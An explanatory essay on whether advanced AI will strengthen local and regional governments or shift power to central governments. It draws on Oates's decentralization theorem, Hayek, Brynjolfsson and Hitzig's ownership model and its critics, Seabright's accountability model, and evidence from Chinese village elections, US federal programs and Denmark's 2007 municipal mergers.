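# Whether advanced AI could strengthen decentralized government rather than erode it

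## What the question asks and what each side claims

In a decentralized government, elected local or regional governments hold real powers of their own, such as the power to tax, run schools or set building rules. Switzerland, with its cantons, and the United States, with its states, are familiar examples, but a country can decentralize without being a federation. AI systems can now write, analyze documents and produce software at low cost. People disagree about whether subnational governments, meaning all those below the national level, will gain from this or lose power to the national government (the center).

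Countries decentralize to very different degrees. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart 2024), a review of the economics of multilevel government, reports that subnational governments collected 55% of tax revenue in Canada in 2019, 53% in Switzerland and 47% in the United States. The average was about 20% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 13% elsewhere. Who makes the decisions also matters. *An Introduction to Decentralization Failure*, by the economist Albert Breton, reserves the word decentralization for devolution, in which the subnational government holds the power. Under delegation, the central government keeps the power and lets one of its local officials, such as a French prefect, adapt national policy to local conditions.

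To use its powers, a government needs administrative capacity, which is the staff, skill, information and money to carry out its decisions. A large state such as California has its own budget analysts, highway engineers and hundreds of lawyers, while in a borough with a handful of employees, one clerk may handle elections, permits and records. Katryna Peart, writing for the International City/County Management Association (ICMA), describes a town of 8,000 people that receives a 100-page update on state funding and has no policy analyst to read it. Departments in such places may consist of one or two people, and long-serving employees carry much of the institutional knowledge in their heads.

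The AI systems in question are mostly large language models, programs that produce text and computer code from written instructions. A developer trains a model once, by adjusting billions of internal numbers called parameters. Training a leading model can occupy tens of thousands of specialized chips for months. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, is far cheaper, and a short answer often costs less than a cent. A town can therefore use a model it could never have built. Most users rent access to a model on a company's computers, but some developers publish their models' parameters. Anyone can then run such an open-weight model on local compute, meaning computers the user owns or controls. The most capable models at any given time, called frontier models, are mostly closed, and open-weight models trail them by some months.

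### The case for each side

The argument that AI favors local government starts from the difficulty small governments have in employing specialists. A large government can keep a water engineer or a telecommunications lawyer busy all year, but a small one may need each for only two weeks, and so goes without. AI offers some of the same skills as needed. Peart's article for ICMA lists uses such as summarizing state and federal rules, drafting grant applications, sorting residents' comments by theme and making old policies searchable before the employees who remember them retire. If AI can also do much of the work of engineers and lawyers, it removes small governments' main handicap and one of the usual reasons for handing their tasks to a larger government. With open-weight models, a town could have this help without anyone's permission. Peart claims much less, and presents AI as a practical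 extension of existing staff.

The opposing side points out that national governments get the same help from AI. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) reports that by 2024 the French government had produced its own model to help Parliament with amendments. A national government can also spend more on compute, which matters long after a model is trained because more chips can run more copies of it and let each copy work longer on a problem. It holds tax and benefit records for the whole country, not just one town, and may be able to get the strongest models first, by contract or by law. Local governments could try to build an alternative together, but *When Decentralization Fails*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds technologists, gives reasons to doubt that they could keep up. Someone would have to pay for the computers,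 set technical standards and settle disputes over data, and communities lack the money, skill and legal authority to do all this by voluntary agreement.

The essay is about the handful of companies that control compute, data and frontier models, not about national governments. Concentration among these companies helps a national government only if it can buy from them or command them more easily than a state or city can. That is plausible for a large country that hosts the companies, but much less plausible for a small country that rents its models from abroad, as its towns do.

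Schneier and Sanders think AI strengthens whoever uses it, whether the user wants to spread power or concentrate it. On this view, both arguments could be correct, because towns could become far more capable while the central government gains even more.

### Competence, independence and relative strength

AI could raise the competence, independence or relative strength of regional and local governments while lowering another of the three. Competence is how well they govern, independence is their ability to act without the central government's consent, and relative strength is their ability to withstand the central government in a conflict.

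Suppose a town wants a drainage ordinance that requires new buildings to hold back rainwater. Its staff can use a model to adapt rules from similar towns, check them against state law and estimate how much water runs off a parking lot in a heavy storm. An engineer still has to review the result. For tasks like this, though, a better model adds little once the draft is sound, and the town loses nothing if the central government has one.

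If the town sues the national government over the route of a highway, each side answers the other's filings, so a model that finds more precedents, or more errors in an expert's report, helps one side at the other's expense. The town's lawyers could do better work than they did before AI and still lose more often. Unlike with the ordinance, the outcome may depend on who has the better model, though a strong claim can still win with an adequate brief because courts weigh law and facts.

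Some tasks that look like the ordinance example are contests, such as applying for grants. A town without a grant writer gains if it is among the first to use AI. If every town uses AI and the fund stays the same size, the applications improve but the towns as a group receive no more money.

A local government can serve its residents well without being independent. A town that runs its permit office on a rented model, for example, relies on a supplier that the central government can order to stop. An older open-weight model on the town's own machines would be less helpful, but nobody could switch it off remotely. Federal grants can also improve local services while giving the central government something to withhold. Agrawal and colleagues report that US federal grants to states and localities rose from 1% of GDP in the 1950s to 5.6% in 2021.

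### Oates's decentralization theorem

Economists' standard account of when local governments should decide for themselves comes from Wallace Oates's 1972 book *Fiscal Federalism*. His decentralization theorem concerns a public good, here a service that all residents of a place share. It assumes that only people within a given area consume the good, and that each level of output costs the same whether a local government or the central government provides it. If local governments then provide the efficient level for their own residents, the result is at least as good as when the central government provides "any specified and uniform level of output across all jurisdictions".

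A short derivation for two towns shows why it is true. Let B₁(q) and B₂(q) be the value, in dollars, that each town's residents place on q units of a service, and let c be the cost of a unit. Then

max [B₁(q₁) − cq₁] + max [B₂(q₂) − cq₂] ≥ max [B₁(q) − cq + B₂(q) − cq]

On the left, each town chooses its own quantity, while on the right, both must use the same one. The left side cannot be smaller, because the towns can always choose the quantity the center would have chosen.

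For example, a riverside town and a hill town might both need their storm drains cleaned, at $10,000 per cleaning. Riverside residents value the first cleaning of the year at $45,000 and the next four at $35,000, $25,000, $15,000 and $5,000. Hill residents value the first three at $25,000, $15,000 and $5,000, and any further cleanings at nothing. The table shows the value left after costs.

| Cleanings per year | Riverside town | Hill town | Both towns |
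|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35,000 | $15,000 | $50,000 |
| 2 | $60,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| 3 | $75,000 | $15,000 | $90,000 |
| 4 | $80,000 | $5,000 | $85,000 |

If each town decides for itself, the riverside town buys four cleanings and the hill town buys two, for a combined benefit of $100,000. A central government that must buy the same number for each does best with three, for a combined benefit of $90,000. The total is $10,000 lower because the riverside town gets one cleaning too few and the hill town pays for one it does not want.

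The theorem has two exceptions. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (Koethenbuerger, 2007) combines them into a single condition, that there are no cost savings from centralization and no effects across borders. The first exception is economies of scale, a fall in unit cost as output grows. If the center's larger crews can clean the drains for $8,000, three cleanings everywhere are worth $102,000, and the center does better than the towns. Supporters of the local side argue that AI shrinks this advantage. If software for planning and inspection lets the towns reach $8,000 as well, their own choices are worth $112,000, and they lead again by $10,000. The other side expects the savings to go mainly to whoever has the most compute and data, in which case the center's advantage grows.

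Towns can also reach a larger scale by pooling services, but this has drawbacks. France requires every town to join a cooperative, which may handle water, waste or roads. Agrawal and colleagues cite research in which these cooperatives raised the average local tax bill by 35%. Public services declined in rural towns that had joined only because they were forced to, as the cooperatives moved libraries and similar services toward larger places.

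The second exception is spillovers, the effects of one jurisdiction's decisions on people outside it. Suppose that each cleaning on the hill also spares the riverside town $9,000 in flood damage. The hill town counts only its own benefit and still stops at two, so the total is $118,000. The center would do better, with $121,000, even though it orders four cleanings everywhere. With a spillover of $5,000, the towns would still do better alone, by $110,000 to $105,000. Koethenbuerger found that larger spillovers do not always strengthen the case for the center. For some preferences, a small increase in spillovers widens the towns' lead, because they spend more in total than the center would and so have more to spill over. This happens only where decentralization is already the better choice, so the basic rule still holds.

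The center can also correct a spillover without taking over the service. In the example, a matching grant that covers 60% of the hill town's costs would lead it to buy a third cleaning, and the total would rise to $122,000. The towns could also do this by themselves. A third cleaning costs the hill town $5,000 more than it is worth to residents there and saves the riverside town $9,000, so both are better off if the riverside town pays the hill town $7,000 to do it. Farmers in eastern Spain have long settled such matters locally. The Cosmos Institute recounts that irrigators' associations divide the water within each canal, and that a tribunal in Valencia has met weekly for at least five centuries to resolve disputes between communities. Such bargains take time and skill, and advocates of bargaining by AI agents hope to make them quick and easy enough to be routine. AI may also add new spillovers,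 since a system that one state permits can do harm in the next.

Both exceptions still assume that the center provides the same service everywhere. Breton objects that Oates made this true by definition, by treating a center that varies its services from place to place as equivalent to a federal system. Real centers do vary their services. Canada's federal government, for example, has different fishing policies on its Atlantic and Pacific coasts. Lockwood (2007), in *Voting, Lobbying, and the Decentralization Theorem*, points out that a benevolent center free to vary its services does at least as well as local governments, and strictly better if there are any spillovers. In the example, such a center would supply four cleanings and two at $8,000 each, and the towns would have no advantage even if AI had cut their costs to the same level.

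A lack of local knowledge usually limits what a central government can take on. In *The New Federalism*, Oates (1982) assigned refuse collection, police and fire protection to state and local governments because they can better respond to their residents' specific needs. He assigned national defense, economic stabilization and most support for the poor to the central government. If AI lets the central government gather and use local knowledge easily, it weakens the case for leaving services to state and local governments. Economists have made this a formal argument that AI favors central control.

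A well-informed center would still have to be benevolent. Lockwood shows that the theorem can fail in both directions under majority voting, because votes do not reflect how strongly people feel. Breton goes further and assumes that officials largely pursue their own interests. On that assumption, the main reason to decentralize is competition, because residents compare their government's performance with that of others, and officials who fall behind risk losing office. A center that tailored every service perfectly to each town would satisfy Oates's test of efficiency, but residents would have no other government to compare it with.

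## An economic model of AI and central control, and the reply to it

In the 1930s and early 1940s, the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an entire economy by setting prices and production targets. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek replied that no board could obtain that information. His essay is still a standard argument for leaving decisions to people with direct knowledge of the facts, and economists who expect AI to favor central control have to answer it.

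### Hayek's argument about local knowledge

Hayek granted that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But much useful knowledge is of another kind, which he called knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. For example, one person knows of an idle machine, and a shipper earns a living by knowing which steamers would otherwise sail half empty.

Such facts do not reach a central authority well because it relies on statistics, which lump together items that differ in location and quality. A decision may depend on exactly those differences. The facts also change from day to day. Hayek thought that economic problems arise only because circumstances change, so people have to adapt faster than a central board can collect reports and issue orders. He concluded that planners must somehow leave these decisions to the "man on the spot".

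That person still has to fit local decisions into the wider economy, which market prices make possible. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and users everywhere economize, mostly without knowing the cause. Governments rarely have such a signal. In the earlier example of the two towns, the hill town faces no price that reflects the flooding its blocked drains cause downstream. Hayek's point about knowledge applies to a town clerk as much as to a shipper, but towns have to coordinate by other means, such as agreements, grants or orders from the center.

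### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model

Transformative AI, meaning systems that can do all the cognitive work humans can, may overturn Hayek's conclusion. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) examines this possibility with a model of a company in which a headquarters, H, works with two local managers, M₁ and M₂. In one example, H is the central office of a café chain and each manager runs a café. Under central ownership, H owns both cafés and their ovens. Under local ownership, each manager owns one café.

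The parties first agree on who owns what. Each then makes an investment that no contract can fully specify, such as a manager's effort to learn what the neighborhood likes to eat. Finally, they produce and bargain over the proceeds. Ownership affects how hard they bargain. A manager who owns the shop can insist on a larger share because he or she could carry on alone if talks with headquarters broke down. Expecting this, the manager has more reason to invest. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed this theory of ownership in the 1980s.

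Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the proceeds using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives each party the average amount its arrival would add to output if the parties arrived in random order. The three parties, headquarters and two managers, can arrive in six orders. A given manager arrives before headquarters in half of them, directly after headquarters and ahead of the other manager in one sixth, and last in one third. The model assumes the two managers cannot team up without headquarters, so a manager who arrives before headquarters produces alone, even if the other manager is already there.

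Let V be the value of a little more investment by one manager when all three parties work together, and let v be its value when that manager works only with headquarters and one shop. Two numbers then describe the business:

- The coordination multiplier λ (lambda) is the factor by which v grows when headquarters directs both shops jointly. It is at least 1.
- The local autonomy parameter α (alpha) is the fraction of v that the manager can achieve alone. It lies between 0 and 1.

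Cafés that share a bakery would have a high λ, and a café that would do nearly as well as an independent shop has a high α. With the Shapley weights, a manager's return on extra investment is

central ownership: V/3 + λv/6

local ownership: V/3 + v/6 + αv/2

The return is higher under central ownership if λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or equivalently λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always invests more when it owns the shops, because it can then fall back on them in bargaining. When λ is above the threshold, everyone therefore invests more under central ownership. The extra investment raises the total surplus because each party pays the full cost of its investment but receives only part of the benefit, and so invests too little to begin with.

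Proposition 1 states that central ownership yields a higher surplus than local ownership if λ > 1 + 3α. For example, if managers could achieve half as much alone (α = 0.5), central ownership is sure to yield the higher surplus when coordination multiplies the value of their investment by more than 2.5.

Proposition 2 adds Hayek's local knowledge. Each shop now comes with an information asset, its manager's knowledge of the neighborhood, and is useless without it. If managers cannot hand this knowledge over, local ownership yields the higher surplus, however large λ is. Headquarters cannot use a second shop without the second manager's knowledge, so λ drops out and a manager's return under central ownership is only V/3 + v/6, to which local ownership adds αv/2. Headquarters invests the same amount in either case, because owning ovens it cannot run without the manager gives it no fallback.

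Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI removes the obstacle that Proposition 2 depends on. Software can digitize archives and operating records, and it can learn tacit knowledge, the know-how people cannot easily write down, from transcripts and recordings of skilled people at work. It also finds patterns that nobody knew about, such as signs of fraud in millions of payments. Once headquarters can copy the knowledge, it can own both the shop and the knowledge, and the test is again whether λ exceeds 1 + 3α.

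Local governments may supply such knowledge themselves. A town that follows the advice to make its old policies searchable before long-serving employees retire becomes more competent, but it also turns what those employees know into files that a state or national agency could copy.

### How much headquarters can process

A headquarters that receives reports from every café may not have time to read them all. Proposition 3 therefore assumes N managers and a headquarters that can process reports from only K of their shops. Coordination multiplies returns by λ for those K shops and does not change returns for the rest.

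The Shapley weights change with the number of managers. A manager still arrives before headquarters half the time, so producing alone keeps its weight of 1/2. The weight on working with headquarters, which was 1/6 for two managers, becomes Φ = (N−1)/(2(N+1)) and approaches 1/2 as N grows. Adding up the incentives of all managers, and leaving out the terms that are the same in both cases, central ownership gives them more reason to invest if

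KΦλv > NΦv + Nαv/2

Dividing both sides by KΦv gives the condition in Proposition 3. If all managers are alike, central ownership yields the higher surplus when

λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N+1)/(N−1))

For two managers and K = 2, this is again λ > 1 + 3α. Now suppose there are 50 managers and α = 0.5. The second factor is 1 + 0.5 × 51/49, or about 1.52. If headquarters can process ten shops, N/K is 5 and the threshold is about 7.6. If AI lets it process all 50, the threshold falls to about 1.5. The table shows the threshold for other values.

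| Shops headquarters can process, out of 50 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| 25 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K because models can take in hundreds or thousands of pages at once, run faster than before, and find relevant facts in very large datasets.

The thresholds are sufficient but not necessary for central ownership to win. With K = 10 and α = 0.5, a λ of 3 is far below the threshold of 7.6, but central ownership could still be better if headquarters' own investment is valuable enough. A rise in K from 10 to 50 therefore does not prove that the best arrangement has changed, since central ownership may have been best all along. The case where knowledge cannot move is the only one for which the model gives a sufficient condition for local ownership to win. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not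 estimate λ or α for any industry, so their model supports a claim about the direction of AI's effect much better than one about its size.

The totals can also hide losses. If headquarters owns all 50 shops but processes information from only ten, the other 40 managers neither benefit from coordination nor own their shops, so they have less incentive to invest than under local ownership. Proposition 3 can still hold because the ten gain so much. A national ministry with time for only the ten largest cities could have a similar effect everywhere else.

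### Reasons that decisions might stay local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig consider several forces that could work against centralization. Some knowledge is hard to copy, including what people read in faces and voices and how they handle rare cases on which little data exists. Communication delays can also favor local decisions. A rover on Mars has to act for itself because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive, though few local governments face significant delays. Laws or public preferences may keep humans in charge of some decisions, such as sentencing in court. They expect the first two forces to keep a shrinking share of decisions local as AI improves. They add that local decisions may have an advantage in turbulent periods, when people need to react quickly to events around them.

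Change was also central to Hayek's argument. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, wrote in a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate that Hayek was concerned with how people create information as well as how they use it. A model trained on everything a town's building inspector has ever written does not contain what the inspector will find at tomorrow's site visit, so somebody still has to go there and care enough to look closely.

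Other recent theory also suggests that the effect depends on the kind of work. In the model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), AI makes firms larger by improving coordination, up to a limit set by the supply of human talent. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts larger firms only where knowledge is stable, as in logistics or routine transaction processing. Where knowledge goes out of date quickly, it predicts that smaller firms do better, because large firms have more old systems to rewrite and more departments that depend on one another. In government, paying pensions resembles the stable case, while deciding which streets to close during a flood is closer to the case where knowledge changes quickly.

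### Goldfarb's reply

Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, argues that AI could also move knowledge and power outward. His paper *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, points out that headquarters has tacit knowledge too. In a restaurant chain, the central office knows how to market the brand and manage suppliers, while the franchise manual already spells out many of the local manager's decisions. If AI gives local owners the central office's skills, they may no longer need the chain.

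Government is a close parallel. If an AI model can supply the specialist knowledge that small towns lack, it helps a town more than a national agency that already had that knowledge.

Goldfarb's other two points concern how much one person can do and how many people will have access. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it in an innovation challenge. He also notes that by late 2024, 40% of US adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, which suggests that people are adopting it faster than they adopted computers or the internet. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason why access to more powerful AI would stay narrow, and Goldfarb thinks competition among developers and openly released models could keep it wide. He does not assume wide access would be good, because it would also spread tools for cyberattacks and misinformation. A national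 government could cite the same dangers to justify restricting access.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede in their paper that if headquarters' knowledge can move to local managers, the same logic can make local ownership feasible where it was not before. But they maintain that central ownership remains more attractive when local units depend heavily on one another.

The formula gives some idea of how much Goldfarb's points could change. Know-how that moves outward raises α, but α cannot exceed 1. With 50 units, raising α from 0 to 1 only about doubles the threshold for central ownership, whereas raising K from 10 to 50 cuts it to a fifth. If AI helps both sides a great deal, raising α from 0.2 to 0.8 and K from 10 to 50, the threshold still falls from about 6.0 to about 1.8. In the model, then, the case for central ownership can grow stronger even as local units become much more capable.

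This result depends heavily on the assumption that managers can coordinate only through headquarters. If they could coordinate directly, they would get some of the benefit that λ represents while keeping control of their own shops. Goldfarb gives the example of Shopify, an online platform that provides many small sellers with logistics, payments and analytics but leaves business decisions to them. Towns are freer than the managers in the model because neighboring towns already share services and sign agreements. AI agents might one day make such agreements easier to reach.

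At a workshop in September 2025, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson answered "maybe" to the idea that AI could empower the periphery as much as the center. As a counterargument, they cited early evidence that a single AI agent does better than a complicated arrangement of several. Those experiments compared ways of dividing one task among AI agents, so they provide little evidence about 50 towns, each with its own strong agent, budget and voters.

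### When workers need less help

Another model reaches a conclusion that sounds like the opposite of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's. Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, divide a firm into workers, who try to solve problems as they come up, and more knowledgeable solvers, who help when workers get stuck. A worker with knowledge z, a number between 0 and 1, can solve that fraction of problems alone. If each request for help takes up a fraction h of a solver's time, one solver can support

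n = 1/(h(1 − z))

workers. With h = 0.5, a solver can support five workers who each solve 60% of their problems, or ten who each solve 80%. Ide and Talamàs call a firm more decentralized when each solver supports more workers, because the workers then settle more problems on their own.

They then add autonomous AI, which can do the work itself as well as give advice. The effect depends on how much it knows:

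- Basic AI, with the knowledge of an ordinary worker, takes over routine tasks, and the best human workers move up to become solvers. Those who remain know less and need more help, so firms become smaller and less decentralized.
- Advanced AI, with the knowledge of a solver, takes over much of the advising, and the least knowledgeable solvers move down to routine work. The workers now know more on average and need less help, so firms become larger and more decentralized.

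An account by IESE Business School uses law firms as an example, with associates as workers and partners as solvers.

Ide and Talamàs define decentralization by who solves the problems, regardless of who owns the firm or can overrule a decision, so their prediction for advanced AI is compatible with Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's. Under this definition, a national benefits agency would be highly decentralized if its local offices handled nearly every case without calling the capital. It would still be what Breton calls delegation, since the national government could take back the power to decide.

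Ide and Talamàs's results are more encouraging about competence. They find that AI that can only advise, as a clerk's chatbot does, benefits the least knowledgeable people most, although total output is lower than with autonomous AI. They also note that the same system may count as basic in a rich economy and advanced in a poorer one. By similar reasoning, a model that answers highway questions less well than a large state's engineers may still answer them better than anyone who works for a small town.

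### From a company to a country

Goldfarb is wary of drawing large conclusions about political systems from a model of firms. When Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss politics, they write mostly about companies, which may gain influence through lobbying and control over information as they grow. A reader who wants to apply the model to a national government and its towns has to supply the missing steps in the argument.

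One of them concerns how governments acquire their powers. In the model, headquarters and managers agree on ownership before they invest, and because they can share the gains, they have reason to choose the most productive arrangement. In government, constitutions, laws and elections decide which level runs the schools. A canton may keep a power because its voters insist on it, even if a national ministry could do the job more cheaply. A national parliament may also take over a service that towns run better, without having to compensate them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that law, policy and social norms limit which arrangements are possible.

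The model's surplus also leaves out any value that people place on making decisions themselves. Residents may want to choose the design of their main square even if a distant planner would pick one they like just as much. Even on efficiency alone, the answer would differ from service to service. λ is probably high for flood control along a river and close to 1 for a public library.

Seabright (1996), in *Accountability and decentralisation in government*, applied the same theory of incomplete contracts to governments and their voters. He assumed that people know whether they are better off but cannot prove it in court, and that they can reward or punish officials only by reelecting them or voting them out. In his model, central government is better able to coordinate policy across regions but is less accountable to each one. He measured this loss of accountability by how much less likely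 it is that one region's welfare will decide whether the government is reelected.

For example, suppose a country has 51 regions of equal size, each as likely to vote against the government as for it, and a majority of regions decides the election. One region's vote affects the result only if the other 50 split evenly, which happens about 11% of the time. With three regions, it would affect the result half the time. If each region elects its own government, its vote always decides the result. A national official therefore has less reason than a local one to work hard for any particular region.

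Seabright found that local control improves performance even when every region wants the same thing. This is a stronger claim than Oates's theorem, in which local governments have an advantage only if residents' wishes differ. So a central government that used AI to learn what everyone wanted would still lack one benefit of local elections. The central government in Seabright's model can adapt its policies to different places, but only in ways that everyone can fully observe. AI could make more things observable, for instance by measuring road damage in every town from camera footage. To that extent it would weaken the case for local control, but it would not make a region's votes any more likely to decide a national election.

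Information also does not protect people from a central authority with bad intentions. Acemoglu cites the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. In Acemoglu's account, Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible.

### Administrative capacity at the center

The number K has a direct counterpart in government. National governments leave much work to local ones because they lack the staff to do or even check it themselves. If AI raises their administrative capacity, they can supervise more places closely or serve residents directly, whether or not that is more efficient.

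Chinese villages provide pre-AI evidence of what a central government may do when it gains capacity. For *The Rise and Fall of Local Elections in China*, Martinez-Bravo, Padró i Miquel and colleagues (2022) collected data on almost four decades of village politics. Elected village leaders spent more on roads and irrigation and resisted unpopular policies such as land seizures and the one-child policy. As regional governments gained resources, villages lost autonomy, though remote villages lost less. *Why Did China Experiment with and then Abandon Village Elections?*, a brief from the Stanford research center SCCEI, concludes that China's government preferred direct control when it was feasible and saw benefits in elections when its bureaucracy was weak.

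The loss was smaller in remote places, as one would expect if the difficulty of supervision had protected the villages. The comparison has limits, because an authoritarian government can restrict village leaders far more easily than Washington can abolish a state's powers. Still, a federal constitution protects subnational governments less when they depend on national money.

In the United States, 20 federal programs send nearly $1.1 trillion through state governments, according to The Times Leader's *GAO says fraud risk high in $1.1T of state-run federal programs* (2026). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, considers these programs vulnerable to fraud because the money often passes from states to other organizations and contractors before it reaches people in need. Checking every payment by hand would take an enormous staff, but AI lets federal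 agencies follow the money much further. FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (2026) reports that the US housing department planned to have an AI system analyze every check its grant recipients write, starting at the end of September 2026. Housing and technology experts worried that officials would use the system for political ends and that it would burden small recipients.

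The center can also get states to use AI on its behalf. States run the federal food aid program SNAP, which serves roughly 36 million people, and the federal government has historically paid for the benefits. Under a new federal law, most states with payment error rates of at least 6% will eventually have to cover 5, 10 or 15% of benefit costs. The national error rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that flags possible mistakes. These states may run the program better as a result, but they are using AI to meet a standard that Washington set and are no more independent than before.

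Closer supervision still leaves the states in charge of the daily work. To replace them in food aid, the federal government would need legal authority and would have to take applications, interview applicants and hear appeals across the country. AI could do a growing share of that work. States have some leverage in disputes with Washington because it cannot easily run these programs without them. If AI makes that easier, states could lose some of that leverage even if they keep all their formal powers.

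## Evidence from before AI: Danish mergers and earlier computers

How much AI could help small governments depends partly on how much of a handicap their size has been. Researchers disagreed about this for decades. *Size, Democracy, and the Economic Costs of Running the Political System* (Blom-Hansen, Houlberg and Serritzlew, 2014) lists six surveys of the research, none of which found clear evidence that larger local governments are cheaper. A survey of 17 British studies concluded that unit costs rise with size. Another, of American and Canadian studies, found that 80% of local government activities have no economies of scale beyond the size of a relatively small municipality.

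Such comparisons are hard to interpret because local governments do not get their size by chance. Towns in financial trouble may merge to save money, which makes large municipalities look expensive for reasons unrelated to size. To isolate the effect of size, researchers need a change imposed from outside on some municipalities but not others, such as Denmark's 2007 mergers.

### Denmark's 2007 reform

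Danish municipalities run schools, child care and care for the elderly, and account for about 42% of the country's public spending. In 2004, a majority in the national parliament agreed that municipalities with fewer than 20,000 residents should merge with neighbors into new ones of about 30,000. The small municipalities had six months to find partners. One could stay separate only if a large neighbor agreed to cooperate with it on services, and just five of more than 200 got such an agreement. On January 1, 2007, the number of municipalities fell from 271 to 98. Of the old ones, 239 had merged into 66, and the other 32 kept their borders.

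The reform resembles a natural experiment, in which outside events change conditions for one group but not another. The national government ordered the mergers, rather than municipalities worried about their administrative costs. Municipalities mostly chose their own partners, but apart from size, only commuting patterns predicted who merged with whom. Blom-Hansen and colleagues prefer the term quasi-experiment because nobody randomly chose which municipalities would merge. The 32 that kept their borders had about 62,000 residents on average, while nearly half of the others had between 5,000 and 10,000 before the reform.

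To allow for such differences, the researchers compared changes over time, a method called difference-in-differences. They added up the administrative costs of the old municipalities within each new border to follow the same areas from 2005 to 2011. About three quarters of these costs are wages. In areas that merged, administration cost 5,254 kroner per resident in 2005 and 5,135 in 2011, a fall of 119. In the other areas it rose by 282, from 5,782 to 6,064. If the merged areas would otherwise have followed the same trend, merging saved them 119 + 282 = 401 kroner per resident, mostly by avoiding the increase that happened elsewhere.

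After adjusting for other influences, such as social problems and travel distances, the researchers estimated the saving in 2011 at 540 kroner, or about €73. Merged municipalities spent only 0.1% less on administration than the comparison group in 2007, but the gap grew each year, to 3.2%, 6.4%, 8.4% and finally 10.4% in 2011.

Administration is a small part of municipal spending, however. *Jurisdiction Size and Local Government Policy Expenditure* (Blom-Hansen, Houlberg and colleagues, 2016) extended the comparison to other services and found no overall saving. *The organization of the local welfare state* (Blom-Hansen, Houlberg and Serritzlew), a later summary of the Danish research, gives the details. The 2016 study covered spending per user in eight areas from 2003 to 2014. Roads and administration became cheaper in the merged municipalities, while programs for the unemployed and other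 labor market activities became more expensive. Spending on schools, child care and elderly care did not depend on size.

This is probably because a merger makes the municipality larger but leaves each school as it was. Most of a school's costs are for teachers, materials and a building, and a school of 300 pupils needs about as many teachers in a large municipality as in a small one. Judging by exam results, quality did not depend on the municipality's size either, since grades rose after the reform by almost the same amount in merged and unmerged municipalities.

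### How much AI could change

Danish municipalities spent €58 billion in 2010, €4 billion of it on administration. A 10% saving on administration would be about 0.7% of total spending. If AI gave a small municipality every administrative advantage that merged municipalities gained, its budget would barely change. AI might still save money in schools or elderly care, but large municipalities could save just as much there, so it would not remove a disadvantage of being small.

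Spending does not fully measure the handicap of being small. A town that goes without a telecommunications lawyer saves the salary and looks efficient, even if it then signs a bad contract. Parliament aimed for 30,000 residents because it considered this the minimum for services of sufficient quality as well as for low costs. AI may therefore help mainly with work that small governments used to do badly or not at all, and that gain would not show up in the Danish accounts.

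The results also cover few very small municipalities. Only 5% of those that merged had fewer than 5,000 residents beforehand. The disadvantages of being small could be much greater in an American borough with a handful of employees, which would make help from AI more valuable there.

Economies of scale in administration have two main sources. Every municipality needs a mayor's office, which costs more per resident in a small one, and a larger staff can specialize. AI can supply specialist skills but does little to reduce the cost of a mayor's office. In very large organizations, information gets lost between layers of management, and leaders find it hard to check whether staff carry out their decisions. Economists therefore expect costs per resident to follow a U-shaped curve, falling as governments grow and rising again once they become too large. AI could lower both ends of the curve. A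 town might then catch up with a mid-sized city without gaining on a national ministry, whose costs of being large would also have fallen. The Danish data cannot show whether this would happen, since few municipalities there have more than 100,000 residents. Blom-Hansen and colleagues also warn that information technology may change the relationship between size and cost.

AI that does the work itself could also create economies of scale where Denmark had none. Suppose a municipality wants an AI tutor that follows its own curriculum. Adapting and testing the tutor may cost €200,000 whether 500 pupils use it or 50,000, which is €400 per pupil in the smaller group and €4 in the larger. A company that sells the same tutor to hundreds of towns could spread the cost among them, but towns that wanted something different would have to pay for the changes themselves.

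If AI makes a small administration cheaper, it has an advantage over merging, because residents keep their own council. An earlier study of the same reform found that mergers lowered people's confidence in their ability to understand and influence local politics by nearly two points on a ten-point scale. Later research, which Blom-Hansen and colleagues summarize, found that turnout and satisfaction with local democracy also fell, though the effects are mostly modest and weaken with time.

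The reform also illustrates the difference between competence and independence. Parliament could redraw local boundaries in a few years, and at the same time it moved environmental regulation from the counties to the municipalities and tax assessment from the municipalities to the state. Cheap administration would have weakened one argument for the mergers, but it would not have given any municipality the legal power to refuse.

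### Computers and discretion in companies

Even where towns keep their borders and budgets, technology can change how many decisions they make for themselves. The best evidence on this comes from companies. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013; final version in *Management Science*, 2014) argues that cheaper communication moves decisions toward the top of an organization, while information technology lets people lower down decide more themselves. A century ago, ambassadors could decide matters of war and peace because consulting their governments took so long. Cheap communication made them more like spokespeople. Nurses, by contrast, gained authority because information technology lets them diagnose many complaints that used to require a doctor.

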